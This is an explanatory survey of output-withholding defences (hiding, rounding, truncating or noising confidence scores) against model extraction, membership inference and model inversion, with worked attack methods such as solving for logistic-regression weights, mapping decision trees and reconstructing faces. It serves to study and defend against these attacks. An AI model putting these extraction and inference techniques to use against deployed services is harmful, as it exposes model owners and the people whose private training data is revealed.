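# Withholding confidence scores and other output details as a defence against attacks on machine-learning models

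## What a model returns and what its owner can withhold

One defence against attacks on a machine-learning model is for its owner to hide, round or otherwise alter part of the output before the user sees it. A photo classifier, for instance, computes a score for every category and picks the category with the highest score. The owner can send the user all of these scores, a few of them, or only the name of the chosen category.

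What a model returns affects security because attackers can use confidence scores and other output details to copy the model, learn which records were in its training data, or reconstruct private inputs. Withholding these details is easy to apply because it needs no retraining, but it can also deprive honest users of information they need. A doctor who consults a diagnostic model, for example, may need to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right. Owners can also expose details by accident. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers class scores that a system does not need to work and that its owner never intended users to see. Attackers may find them in the service's replies or logs.

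### One query at five levels

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, among them dog, cat, horse and ship. The last layer of the network produces ten raw numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. A logit can be any real number. To turn the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities, the network applies a function called softmax:

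$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the ten results add up to 1. Suppose a picture of a dog gives logits of 6.0 for dog, 4.5 for cat, 3.0 for horse, 2.0 for deer, 1.0 each for bird and frog, 0 for airplane, −1.0 each for automobile and truck, and −2.0 for ship. Softmax gives dog 0.76374, cat 0.17041 and horse 0.03802, and the other seven classes total less than 0.03. Each of these probabilities is a confidence score, and the full list of ten is the confidence vector.

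Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted what a service might return into five levels. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, took over that list and numbered the levels S1 to S5. For the dog picture they look like this:

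| Level | What the user receives | Reply to the dog picture | Most bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The most likely label | dog | 3.3 |
| S2 | That label and its score | dog 0.76374 | about 20 |
| S3 | The top k labels and their scores (here k = 3) | dog 0.76374, cat 0.17041, horse 0.03802 | about 54 |
| S4 | All labels and their scores | ten scores, from dog 0.76374 down to ship 0.00026 | about 131 |
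| S5 | All logits | ten logits, from 6.0 down to −2.0 | 640 |

An attacker at S1 has label-only access, which cryptographers call the hard-label setting. Commercial services have often returned more than the label. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) reported that the more popular arrangement among cloud providers was a query interface that returns the predicted label with its confidence score.

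The step from S5 to S4 removes only one piece of information. Adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reveal that constant. The difference between any two logits can still be calculated, because it equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.76374 for dog and 0.17041 for cat show that the logit for dog is 1.5 higher than the logit for cat. An owner who publishes precise scores for every class is therefore, in effect, publishing the logits up to an added constant.

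### Counting the bits

The last column of the table is calculated from the number of possible replies. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and a reply with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A label from a ten-class classifier therefore carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, and a label from a two-class classifier carries at most one.

For the full confidence vector, think of each score as a number of units of 0.00001. The ten scores then divide 100,000 units among ten classes, and the number of ways to do that is

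$$\binom{100{,}009}{9} \approx 2^{131}$$

which is where the 131 bits come from. (Rounding each score separately can push the total slightly off 1, which adds a few bits at most.) The 640 bits for logits assume ten numbers of 64 bits each, the precision on which the earlier weight-extraction attacks relied.

Moving from S4 to S1 cuts the ceiling by a factor of about 40. The amount the attacker learns may not fall by the same factor, partly because a reply reaches its ceiling only if every possible reply was equally likely beforehand. Someone who sends a clear photograph of a dog and gets back "dog" learns almost nothing, and replies from a model that gives nearly every picture a top score above 0.999 carry only a small fraction of their 131-bit ceiling.

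Many of the bits may also be useless for a given attack. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that had learned from a billion Instagram images and could return a score for each of 1,000 classes. They sent it about 130,000 pictures and trained their own networks on the replies. The larger of their two copies placed the correct class among its five best guesses 84.81% of the time when the replies held all 1,000 scores and 85.00% when they held only the five highest, so hiding the other 995 did not reduce the copy's accuracy. The same network trained on the ordinary public labels, without the victim's replies, reached 83.50%.

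Conversely, a very short output can reveal a lot. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) examined models that look for security flaws in software, and asked which of their outputs best showed whether a given record had been in the training data. Logits and the loss revealed the most. The loss is a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the score for the true class, which is about 0.27 for the dog picture. The attacker needs even less information, only a yes or a no, and even a 3.3-bit label has room for that.

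The ceiling sets a minimum number of queries. A network with a million weights, each recovered to 16 bits of precision, holds 16 million bits if none of the weights can be predicted from the others. Extracting them would take at least 4.8 million queries if the model returns only labels, compared with about 122,000 if it returns confidence vectors to five decimal places. Withholding the scores therefore raises the minimum substantially but does not make extraction impossible, and Carlini and colleagues extracted nearly a million weights from labels alone.

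### Ways to change the output

An output transformation is any change that the owner makes to the output before the user sees it. Five of them recur throughout the literature:

| Transformation | Example with the dog picture |
|---|---|
| Withholding | Return "dog" and no score |
| Top-k truncation | With k = 2, return dog 0.76374 and cat 0.17041, and drop the other eight |
| Rounding | Return dog 0.76, cat 0.17, horse 0.04 and so on, with four classes at 0.00 |
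| Temperature scaling | With T = 2, return dog 0.47, cat 0.22 and so on |
| Added noise | Add 0.3 to the dog logit and subtract 0.4 from the cat logit, then return dog 0.85, cat 0.09 and so on |

Rounding to two decimals brings the ceiling for the full vector down from 131 bits to about 42.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before softmax, so that $p_i = \exp(z_i/T)/\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)$. A T above 1 flattens the scores and keeps their order. This is a weak defence on its own, because a user who knows T and has the whole vector at good precision can recover the original scores by raising each score to the power T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also reports weak protection in experiments on language models. A T of 1.1 or 1.2 lowered the attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing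 and 1 for a perfect attack, by less than 2%. A T of 1.5 lowered it by 8.8%, but the model then produced repetitive and incoherent text.

The problem with adding noise is that it can change the answer. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026), the defender adds a separate random number to each logit before applying softmax, drawing each number from the Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and heavy tails). Small amounts of noise weakened the attack, though the amount needed varied between models. If the noise for the dog picture were −0.8 for dog and +0.9 for cat, the service would answer "cat". The vulnerability-prediction study avoids this by choosing the label from the original logits and altering only the numbers returned with it. Defences that hide or alter the scores but leave the predicted label unchanged are called confidence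 masking.

Terms for these defences vary. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) uses "output masking" for releasing only labels or top-k scores, while the vulnerability-prediction study uses it for replacing the largest logit with zero. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, groups all these defences under "obscure confidence" in its *Input threats* guidance. It advises owners to remove scores or make them coarser. It makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where the user needs the score, but still recommends rounding the score or adding noise.

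### What attackers are after

Most of the attacks these transformations should stop are inference attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to learn something secret about the model or its data.

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a model by querying it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three grades of success. A high-accuracy copy gives correct answers. A high-fidelity copy gives the same answers as the original model, including its mistakes. A functionally equivalent copy matches the original on every possible input. An attacker cannot recover the exact original weights of common networks, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

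Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on the records of patients with some illness, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion uses the outputs to reconstruct an input or a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's genetic marker or a typical face for one class of a face-recognition model. De Cristofaro doubts that reconstructing a typical face always counts as a breach, since a good classifier necessarily reveals what its classes look like.

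An evasion attack tries to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker alters an input slightly until it crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, divides these attacks into score-based ones, which use confidence scores or logits to move the input towards the boundary, and decision-based ones, which use only the predicted label.

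Withholding output details is a defence against attackers with black-box access, who can send inputs and read outputs but know little or nothing else about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute the logits directly, so withholding them from the service's replies achieves nothing.

A black-box attacker also has a query budget, the number of queries that money, time or the service's limits allow. De Cristofaro put the price of a typical image-classification service at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so the 4.8 million label queries worked out above would cost $4,800 to $48,000. OWASP estimates that inversion takes thousands of queries, as does evasion by an attacker who knows nothing about the model, while membership inference against a known person can take as few as one. Vassilev and colleagues give a lower figure for recent black-box evasion, typically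 under 1,000 queries. Under a limit of one query per minute, an attack of 10,000 queries would take about a week.

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the side of the training data. Take a randomised procedure A, such as a training algorithm, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

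Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The two standard methods add noise during training. DP-SGD adds it to the updates to the model's weights, and PATE adds it to the votes of many "teacher" models that label examples for a "student". The guarantee therefore holds for anything the finished model returns, including logits. Rounding the outputs does not provide this guarantee. Adding noise to the outputs does so only if the noise is scaled to the largest change one record could cause in them, which is hard to calculate for a deep network. Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat and requires more computation.

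### Models that do not return a class

The five levels fit models that derive a label from underlying scores, but many models work differently. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners across many kinds of AI and describes some of the differences.

A regression model returns a number, such as a house price of 312,400 euros or a patient's expected stay of 4.6 days. This output is non-discrete, meaning it is not drawn from a few fixed labels. Some regression models add an error margin, which an owner could withhold like a confidence score. Many return only the number, so the detail an owner might withhold is the answer itself. Object detection and image segmentation models return more elaborate outputs, such as the coordinates of a box around each pedestrian or a class for every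 pixel.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that outputs an action for each state of an agent's surroundings. An agent that picks among four moves in a game may compute a probability for each, which gives its output the same form as a classifier's. If the agent steers a vehicle, the action may be an angle of −3.2 degrees, with no list of alternatives behind it. An onlooker may receive no output from the model and see only the vehicle turn.

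Data mining is the search for structure in existing data. It may return groups of similar customers, or a rule about which products people buy together. Often nobody submits new inputs, so there may be no queries or replies, only a finding that someone inside the company reads.

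## The first attacks on confidence scores and the first test of hiding them, 2005 to 2016

A spammer who sends a test message to their own account learns only whether the filter let it through. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out what an attacker can achieve with such yes-or-no labels. They studied linear classifiers, which many spam filters used at the time. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input (a number that describes one aspect of it) by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

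### Line search with labels alone

The attacker needs one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes. The attacker changes the flagged input's features one by one to match the other input until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature finds a point just on the unflagged side of the decision boundary, and the attacker then moves a known distance away from the boundary. Next, the attacker measures how far each remaining feature must move, on its own, before the classifier flags the input again. A feature with half the weight of another must move twice as far, so the distances give the weights.

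Each query in a binary search halves the interval in which the boundary can lie, so ten more queries per feature make the estimate of a weight about a thousand times more precise. But the attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the weights from labels, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by ten would leave every label unchanged.

The method needs features that vary continuously, but a word is either in an email or not. For yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their spam experiment, the attacker therefore tried only to get a message past the filter with as few changed words as possible, not to recover the weights.

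They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. When the attacker could add or remove 1,000 common words, the attack took a median of 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a 23,000-word dictionary, it took 261,000 and 119,000 queries respectively. More than half of the disguised messages used at most 17% more changes than the minimum needed. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker could not begin the attack because they never found a word that flipped the label.

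Lowd and Meek left open when attackers could reverse-engineer models that return a number, such as a car-insurance rate.

### Working backwards from a dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced model inversion. They attacked a model that returns a number, aiming to learn a patient's genes rather than the model itself. Their case study was warfarin, a drug against blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Doctors can estimate it with a linear regression on a patient's age, height, weight, genes and medical history.

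The attacker has this model, the dose that a particular patient takes, and some background facts about the patient. The attacker also has two kinds of statistics that researchers often publish with a model: how common each feature value is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. To guess the genotype, the attacker fills in each possible value v, runs the model, and gives v the weight

$$\sum_{x\,:\,x_t = v} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

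The sum covers every candidate record x that fits the known facts and has v as its genotype. The factor π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x), and $p_i(x_i)$ is the share of patients whose feature i has the value $x_i$. The attacker picks the genotype with the largest weight.

In an invented example, the model predicts that one patient needs 5 mg a day if the genotype is G/G, 4 mg if it is A/G and 3 mg if it is A/A. The model's typical error is 1 mg, the three genotypes are equally common, and the patient takes 3.2 mg. The weights are then 10% for G/G, 38% for A/G and 51% for A/A, so the attacker guesses A/A.

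On real patients, the attack predicted the VKORC1 genotype with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype did about five points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing. The attack was only about three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of its gain over guessing came from the real link between the gene and the dose, which a good dosing model has to capture.

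The model returned only a dose, and withholding that would have made the model useless, so Fredrikson and colleagues tried differential privacy instead. Values of ε up to 1 protected the genotype, but in simulated clinical trials, values up to 5 raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by as much as 26% over standard dosing.

### Following the score to a face

The warfarin method tries every possible value of whatever the attacker doesn't know, which is infeasible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used the confidence score to direct the search. They attacked three models that recognise the 40 people in a public collection of face photographs.

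The attacker knows a person's name and starts from a blank image. At each step, they work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's score for that name, then shift all the pixels in the direction that raises the score. This is gradient descent on $1 - p_{\text{name}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's score for the name on image $x$.

The attack worked best on a softmax regression, a model whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. An attacker who had the weights could reconstruct each face in 1.4 seconds. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw each reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the matching person or said that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing.

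An attacker without the weights can estimate the same slopes by raising and lowering the value of one pixel at a time and comparing the scores. That takes about 20,600 queries per step. On the softmax model, the resulting images looked identical to those made with the weights. For the two larger networks, which needed thousands of steps, the researchers estimated that the attack would take 50 to 80 days per face.

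Rounding spoils this estimate. Suppose changing one pixel moves the score from 0.0251 to 0.0252. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, the attacker sees 0.03 both times and concludes that the pixel has no effect. Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on the softmax model with scores rounded to steps of 0.001 to 0.1. With steps of 0.05 the result was no longer a recognisable face, and with 0.1 the attack produced no image. They concluded that a face-recognition service could return rounded scores that resist reconstruction and are still useful for many purposes.

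That is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and one attack. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether an attacker could adapt. An obvious adaptation would be to change many pixels at once, so that the score moves by more than a rounding step. Another would be to copy the model and run the fast version of the attack on the copy.

### Solving for the weights

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed how easily an attacker could make such a copy. They looked at five services that let customers train a model online and then sell or use its predictions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML (a smaller company that specialised in decision trees) returned confidence scores along with labels, while PredictionIO, an open-source service, did not.

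Their simplest target was logistic regression, which every one of these services offered. For an input x with d features, the model has d weights, written together as w, and a bias β. Its score for the positive class is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Solving for the part in brackets gives

$$\ln \frac{p(x)}{1 - p(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p(x), so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each reply gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and d + 1 equations are enough to find them if none is redundant.

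Take a model with two features, w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know these values sends three queries:

| Query | Exact score | ln(p/(1−p)) | Rounded score | ln(p/(1−p)) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622459 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 | positive |
| (1, 0) | 0.924142 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 | positive |
| (0, 1) | 0.377541 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 | negative |

With exact scores, the attacker can recover the whole model from three queries. The reply to (0, 0) gives β = 0.5. The reply to (1, 0) gives w₁ + β = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and the reply to (0, 1) gives w₂ + β = −0.5, so w₂ = −1.

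With scores rounded to two decimals, the same steps give w₁ ≈ 1.95, w₂ ≈ −0.98 and β ≈ 0.49. These errors are small and partly cancel when the copy assigns labels. The copy's decision boundary crosses the first axis at −0.2507 instead of −0.25, and both boundaries cross the second axis at 0.5. The effect of rounding depends on the query. An error of 0.005 in the score shifts the logarithm by 0.02 when the score is near 0.5 and by about 0.07 when it is near 0.92. A score above 0.995 rounds to 1.00, which makes the logarithm infinite. An attacker can reduce the error by choosing queries close to the decision boundary and by sending more of them.

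With labels only, infinitely many models fit the three replies, so the attacker has to use line search. The label flips somewhere between (0, 0) and (0, 1), and ten halvings place the crossing at 0.5 to within about 0.001. On the other axis, (1, 0) has the same label as (0, 0), so the attacker tries (−1, 0), gets a negative label, and places that crossing at −0.25 with ten more halvings. At both crossings w · x + β is zero, so w₂ = −2β and w₁ = 4β. After 24 queries instead of three, the attacker knows the ratio w₁ : w₂ : β = 4 : −2 : 1 to about three digits. That ratio fits both the true model and a doubled version with w = (4, −2) and β = 1. The copy can therefore give the same labels as the true model but different scores. At (1, 0), for example, the true model's score is 0.924 and the doubled version's is 0.993.

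Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores to attack logistic regression models trained on six datasets with between 2 and 112 features. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy cost less than ten cents. The number of queries, and therefore the cost, doesn't depend on the size of the training data.

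A softmax regression with c classes and d input features has c(d + 1) unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues recovered them numerically, by adjusting a copy until its scores matched those returned by the original model. On census data with 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave 99.96% agreement on test data and 530 gave 100%. In principle, 106 well-chosen queries would determine this model's behaviour completely if the scores were precise enough, because the differences between logits can be calculated from the scores and are linear in the unknowns.

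The same numerical method worked on neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Their equations are harder to solve because the search can get stuck on an imperfect copy. An average of 5,410 queries gave more than 99.9% agreement between the copy and the original, and ten times as many gave 100% on the tested inputs.

The researchers also tested the attack on a live service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Attacking a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

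Copying a model first also let attackers carry out model inversion with fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the softmax face model from the 2015 study, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. They estimated that inverting the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries, even with only one search step per face. They did not try the combined attack on rounded scores, so the 2015 rounding result had still not been tested directly.

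### Scores as names for the leaves of a tree

Equation solving fails on a decision tree, which sends each input through a series of questions to an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score, so the score jumps between leaves rather than changing smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the label and score together to identify the leaf that an input had reached, which works if no two leaves share both.

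BigML's scores suited this purpose because of how the company calculated them. BigML's *put some confidence in your predictions* (2012) defines the confidence of a leaf as the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion. If n training records reached the leaf and a share $\hat p$ of them had the leaf's label, the confidence is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

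A leaf where 48 of 52 records match the label gets a confidence of 0.8182, and a leaf where two of three match gets 0.2076. Small differences in the counts show up in the later decimals. A leaf with 49 matches out of 53 would get 0.821, compared with 0.818 for the first leaf, and both scores round to 0.82 at two decimals.

The path-finding attack uses these identifiers to map the tree. Suppose the inputs are a size from 0 to 100 and a colour, and the attacker starts with size 50 and colour red. Setting the size to 0 and then to 100 returns the identifiers of two other leaves, so the tree must split on size. Binary searches locate the splits at 40 and 60, so the starting leaf covers sizes between 40 and 60. The attacker then tries every other colour at size 50. Each query that returns a new identifier becomes the starting point for another round, until no unexplored leaves remain.

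A faster version relied on another feature of BigML's service, which accepted queries with missing values. When the service reached a question about a missing value, it stopped and returned the prediction stored at that point. The attacker could therefore start with an empty query and uncover the tree layer by layer from the top.

On a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, the basic attack took 1,722 queries and the layered one 1,150, and both recovered the tree exactly. Shared scores hindered the basic attack more on a tree that predicted how people like their steak, because its 193 leaves had only 28 distinct identifiers. The basic attack matched that tree's predictions on 92% of test data, and the layered attack matched them on 100%, with 4,013 queries.

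The record counts behind these scores can themselves be sensitive. Fredrikson and colleagues had used them in 2015 to invert two trees that BigML's users had published, one of them trained on the same steak survey. Anyone who downloaded a tree could see the counts. The attack used a respondent's other answers to predict whether that person had admitted to cheating on a partner. With the counts, all of its "yes" predictions were correct, compared with 86% without them, but in both cases it found only 21% of the people who had said yes. On a second survey, which asked about watching pornographic films, the counts raised the share of correct "yes" predictions from 39% to 100%, but the attack found fewer than 1% of the people who had said yes.

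### The price of hiding the scores

Tramèr and colleagues then repeated their extraction attacks with labels only. For binary models they could use Lowd and Meek's line search. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker labels some random inputs with the victim model and trains a copy on them. The attacker then queries the victim model on inputs near the copy's decision boundary, where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the new labels. This repeats until the query budget runs out.

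| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41, for 100% agreement | 827 for over 99% (adaptive retraining), or about 2,050 by line search |
| Softmax regression, three or more classes | 260, for 100% agreement | 26,000 for over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410, for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for 99.16% on test data |

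With the scores hidden, copying a two-class model took 20 to 50 times more queries, and copying a softmax regression took about 100 times more. Copying the neural networks took 20 times more queries, and the label-only copies were also worse, agreeing with the original model on only 98.24% of random inputs. For the networks, choosing queries adaptively was little better than choosing them at random.

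Line search takes many queries because each feature needs a separate search. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives the number of queries as proportional to $d \log(1/(a\varepsilon))$, where ε is the error that the attacker accepts and a is the smallest weight relative to the length of the whole weight vector. A feature with a tiny weight has to change a lot before the label flips, which lengthens the search. Line search also fails if the labels contain noise. Lowd and Meek had noted that an attacker can't run a line search on each feature when the service itself converts the user's input into features. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining worked about as well in that setting as before.

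Support vector machines, another common kind of classifier, don't compute class probabilities, so there were none to hide. Adaptive retraining produced copies of non-linear support vector machines that had over 99% agreement with the originals, using an average of 2,050 labels.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't test path finding or retraining on trees with labels alone, so the paper doesn't measure how much harder trees are to copy without scores. Without scores, all leaves with the same label look the same, so a two-class tree has only two identifiers. For trees with yes-or-no features, the best label-only method the researchers knew could take exponentially more queries than path finding. In theory, hiding scores may therefore protect trees better than it protects the other models.

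*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questioned query counts this low, naming Tramèr and colleagues' extraction of a neural network among the results that look too good compared with those in the related field of active learning. It argues that reported extraction attacks succeed mostly because of the data the attackers already have. This objection is weaker against equation solving, which can use random inputs instead of realistic data. The small size of the networks is a better reason for caution, since even the largest had only 2,225 unknowns.

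### Which decimals mattered

Owners can round the scores instead of removing them. In 2016 BigML returned five decimals and Amazon 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on softmax regressions with scores rounded to two to five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals didn't weaken the attack. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack still did far better than adaptive retraining with labels only.

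Classification trees were more sensitive, because rounding gives more leaves the same identifier. For most of them, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the layered attack. Two trees held out until two decimals, including one with 318 leaves that all had distinct identifiers. (Rounding the confidence did nothing to protect regression trees, whose predicted numbers already identify the leaves.)

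Rounding scores to two decimals did little to protect a softmax regression from copying, while in the 2015 experiment rounding to steps of 0.05 stopped face reconstruction on the same type of model. Face reconstruction compared pairs of nearly identical inputs, whose scores differ by less than a rounding step. Copying by equation solving can use inputs that are far apart, so the rounding error is small compared with the differences between their scores.

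Tests on neural networks fit this pattern. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding scores to two decimals had no effect on any of the model-stealing attacks. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but did not stop it. Even when the researchers rounded each score to 0 or 1, the copied model was over 80% accurate in most cases. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) says rounding can disrupt attacks that infer a network's weights from tiny changes in its output, but concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent such extraction, partly because other attacks need only labels.

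### Who would still pay

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that removing the scores and rejecting incomplete queries would stop many of their attacks, including those that needed the fewest queries. But they considered the remaining label-only attacks "potentially harmful" and concluded that some attackers would have good reason to run them.

Copying a model to avoid paying for predictions saves money only if the customer needs more predictions than the number of queries used to copy it. That threshold is about 41 for a logistic regression that returns scores, and 108,200 for one of the small networks when it returns only labels. The researchers doubted that label-only attacks on networks offered any financial advantage.

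An attacker who wants to evade a fraud or intrusion detector weighs the cost differently, because the reward doesn't depend on the price of a prediction. At Google's minimum price, the 26,000 queries needed to copy an average softmax regression would have cost $13, and the 108,200 needed for a small network about $54. But if a network with a million weights also needed 100 queries per weight, copying it from labels would have cost $50,000 at the same price, and in 2016 nobody had shown that the attack would work at that size.

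## Defences that change the scores and keep the label, from 2017

The attacks of 2014 to 2016 used a model's outputs to copy the model, infer a patient's genes or reconstruct a face. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) showed that confidence scores can also reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Many later defences still return scores but try to avoid revealing this.

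### Recognising training records by their scores

A model often gives higher confidence scores to records it was trained on than to new ones. It might give the right class a score of 0.98 for a training record and 0.70 for a similar new record. An attacker who knew the size of this gap for a given model could use it to spot the training records, but measuring the gap seems to require the secret training data.

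Shokri and colleagues got around this with shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. If the target was trained with Google's training service, the attacker uses the same service. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they send it those records and an equal number of others, and mark the resulting confidence vectors "in" or "out". They then train an attack model for each class to tell the two groups apart, and apply these models to the target's outputs.

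An attacker without similar data can generate it by starting from a random record and keeping only the changes that raise the target model's score for a chosen class. This took an average of 156 queries per record and works only if the service returns scores.

In one test, Google's service trained a model on 10,000 shopping histories. Each record had 600 yes-or-no features for products, and the model predicted which of 100 shopping styles it belonged to. The model was right on 99.9% of its training records but only 66% of new ones, a sign of overfitting. Of the records that the attack flagged as training data, 93.5% were, compared with 50% for guessing, and the attack found nearly all of the training records. With the same shoppers divided into only two styles, the share of flagged records that were training data fell to 50.5%.

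Shokri and colleagues then tested several output transformations on networks that they had trained themselves. This table gives the share of records that the attack classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| What the service returns | Shopping records | Texas hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| The three highest scores | 92% | 83% |
| The top label and its score | 89% | 82% |
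| All scores, rounded to three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| All scores, at temperature 5 | 88% | 79% |
| All scores, at temperature 20 | 84% | 76% |
| The top label only | 66% | 73% |

Truncation and rounding barely helped, because the top score alone shows most of the difference between training records and new ones. Hiding every score helped much more, but the attack still did better than guessing because the network made different mistakes on the two kinds of record.

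Reducing overfitting worked better. Penalising large weights during training cut the attack's accuracy on the hospital network to 66% and raised the network's accuracy on new records from 55% to 56%. A much stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 52% but also cut the network's accuracy to 35%.

The attack soon required less computation. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a simple threshold rule was nearly as accurate as the shadow-model attack, and *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaced the many shadow models with one.

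### MemGuard: noise aimed at the attack model

The attack model is itself a classifier, so small, deliberate changes to its input can mislead it. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, turned this into a defence. The defender trains their own membership classifier g, which takes a confidence vector s and returns the probability that the record was in the training data. The defender then looks for a random way of choosing noise n that solves

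$$\min \; \big|\, \mathbb{E}[g(s+n)] - 0.5 \,\big|$$

subject to

$$\arg\max_j (s_j+n_j) = \arg\max_j s_j, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|n\|_1 \le \epsilon, \qquad s_j+n_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j (s_j+n_j) = 1$$

The target is 0.5 because the membership classifier's answer is then no better than a random guess. If the noise always made the answer wrong, an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse it. The first constraint keeps the top class the same. The second limits the average distortion, where $\|n\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores and can be at most 2. The last two ensure that the altered scores are still probabilities.

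Jia and colleagues solve this approximately in two phases. The first looks for the smallest noise vector r that brings g to 0.5. It adjusts the logits and recalculates softmax, so the result is always a valid set of probabilities. For the dog picture, suppose that g gives 0.8 for the true scores and that the search finds this vector:

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Other seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
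| True scores s | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noise r | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Altered scores s + r | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The distortion is 0.26 + 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.52. The second phase adds the noise r with probability $\min(\epsilon/\|r\|_1, 1)$ and otherwise returns the true scores. With a budget of ε = 0.26, the probability is one half and g averages 0.65. With a budget of 0.52 or more, the defender always adds the noise and g averages 0.5. The budget limits only the average distortion, so with ε = 0.26 a user who receives the altered scores gets twice the budgeted distortion.

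If the service chose at random each time, an attacker could repeat a query, collect both versions of the scores and work out from their frequencies which was true. MemGuard therefore derives the choice from a hash of the coarsened input, so a repeated query always gets the same reply.

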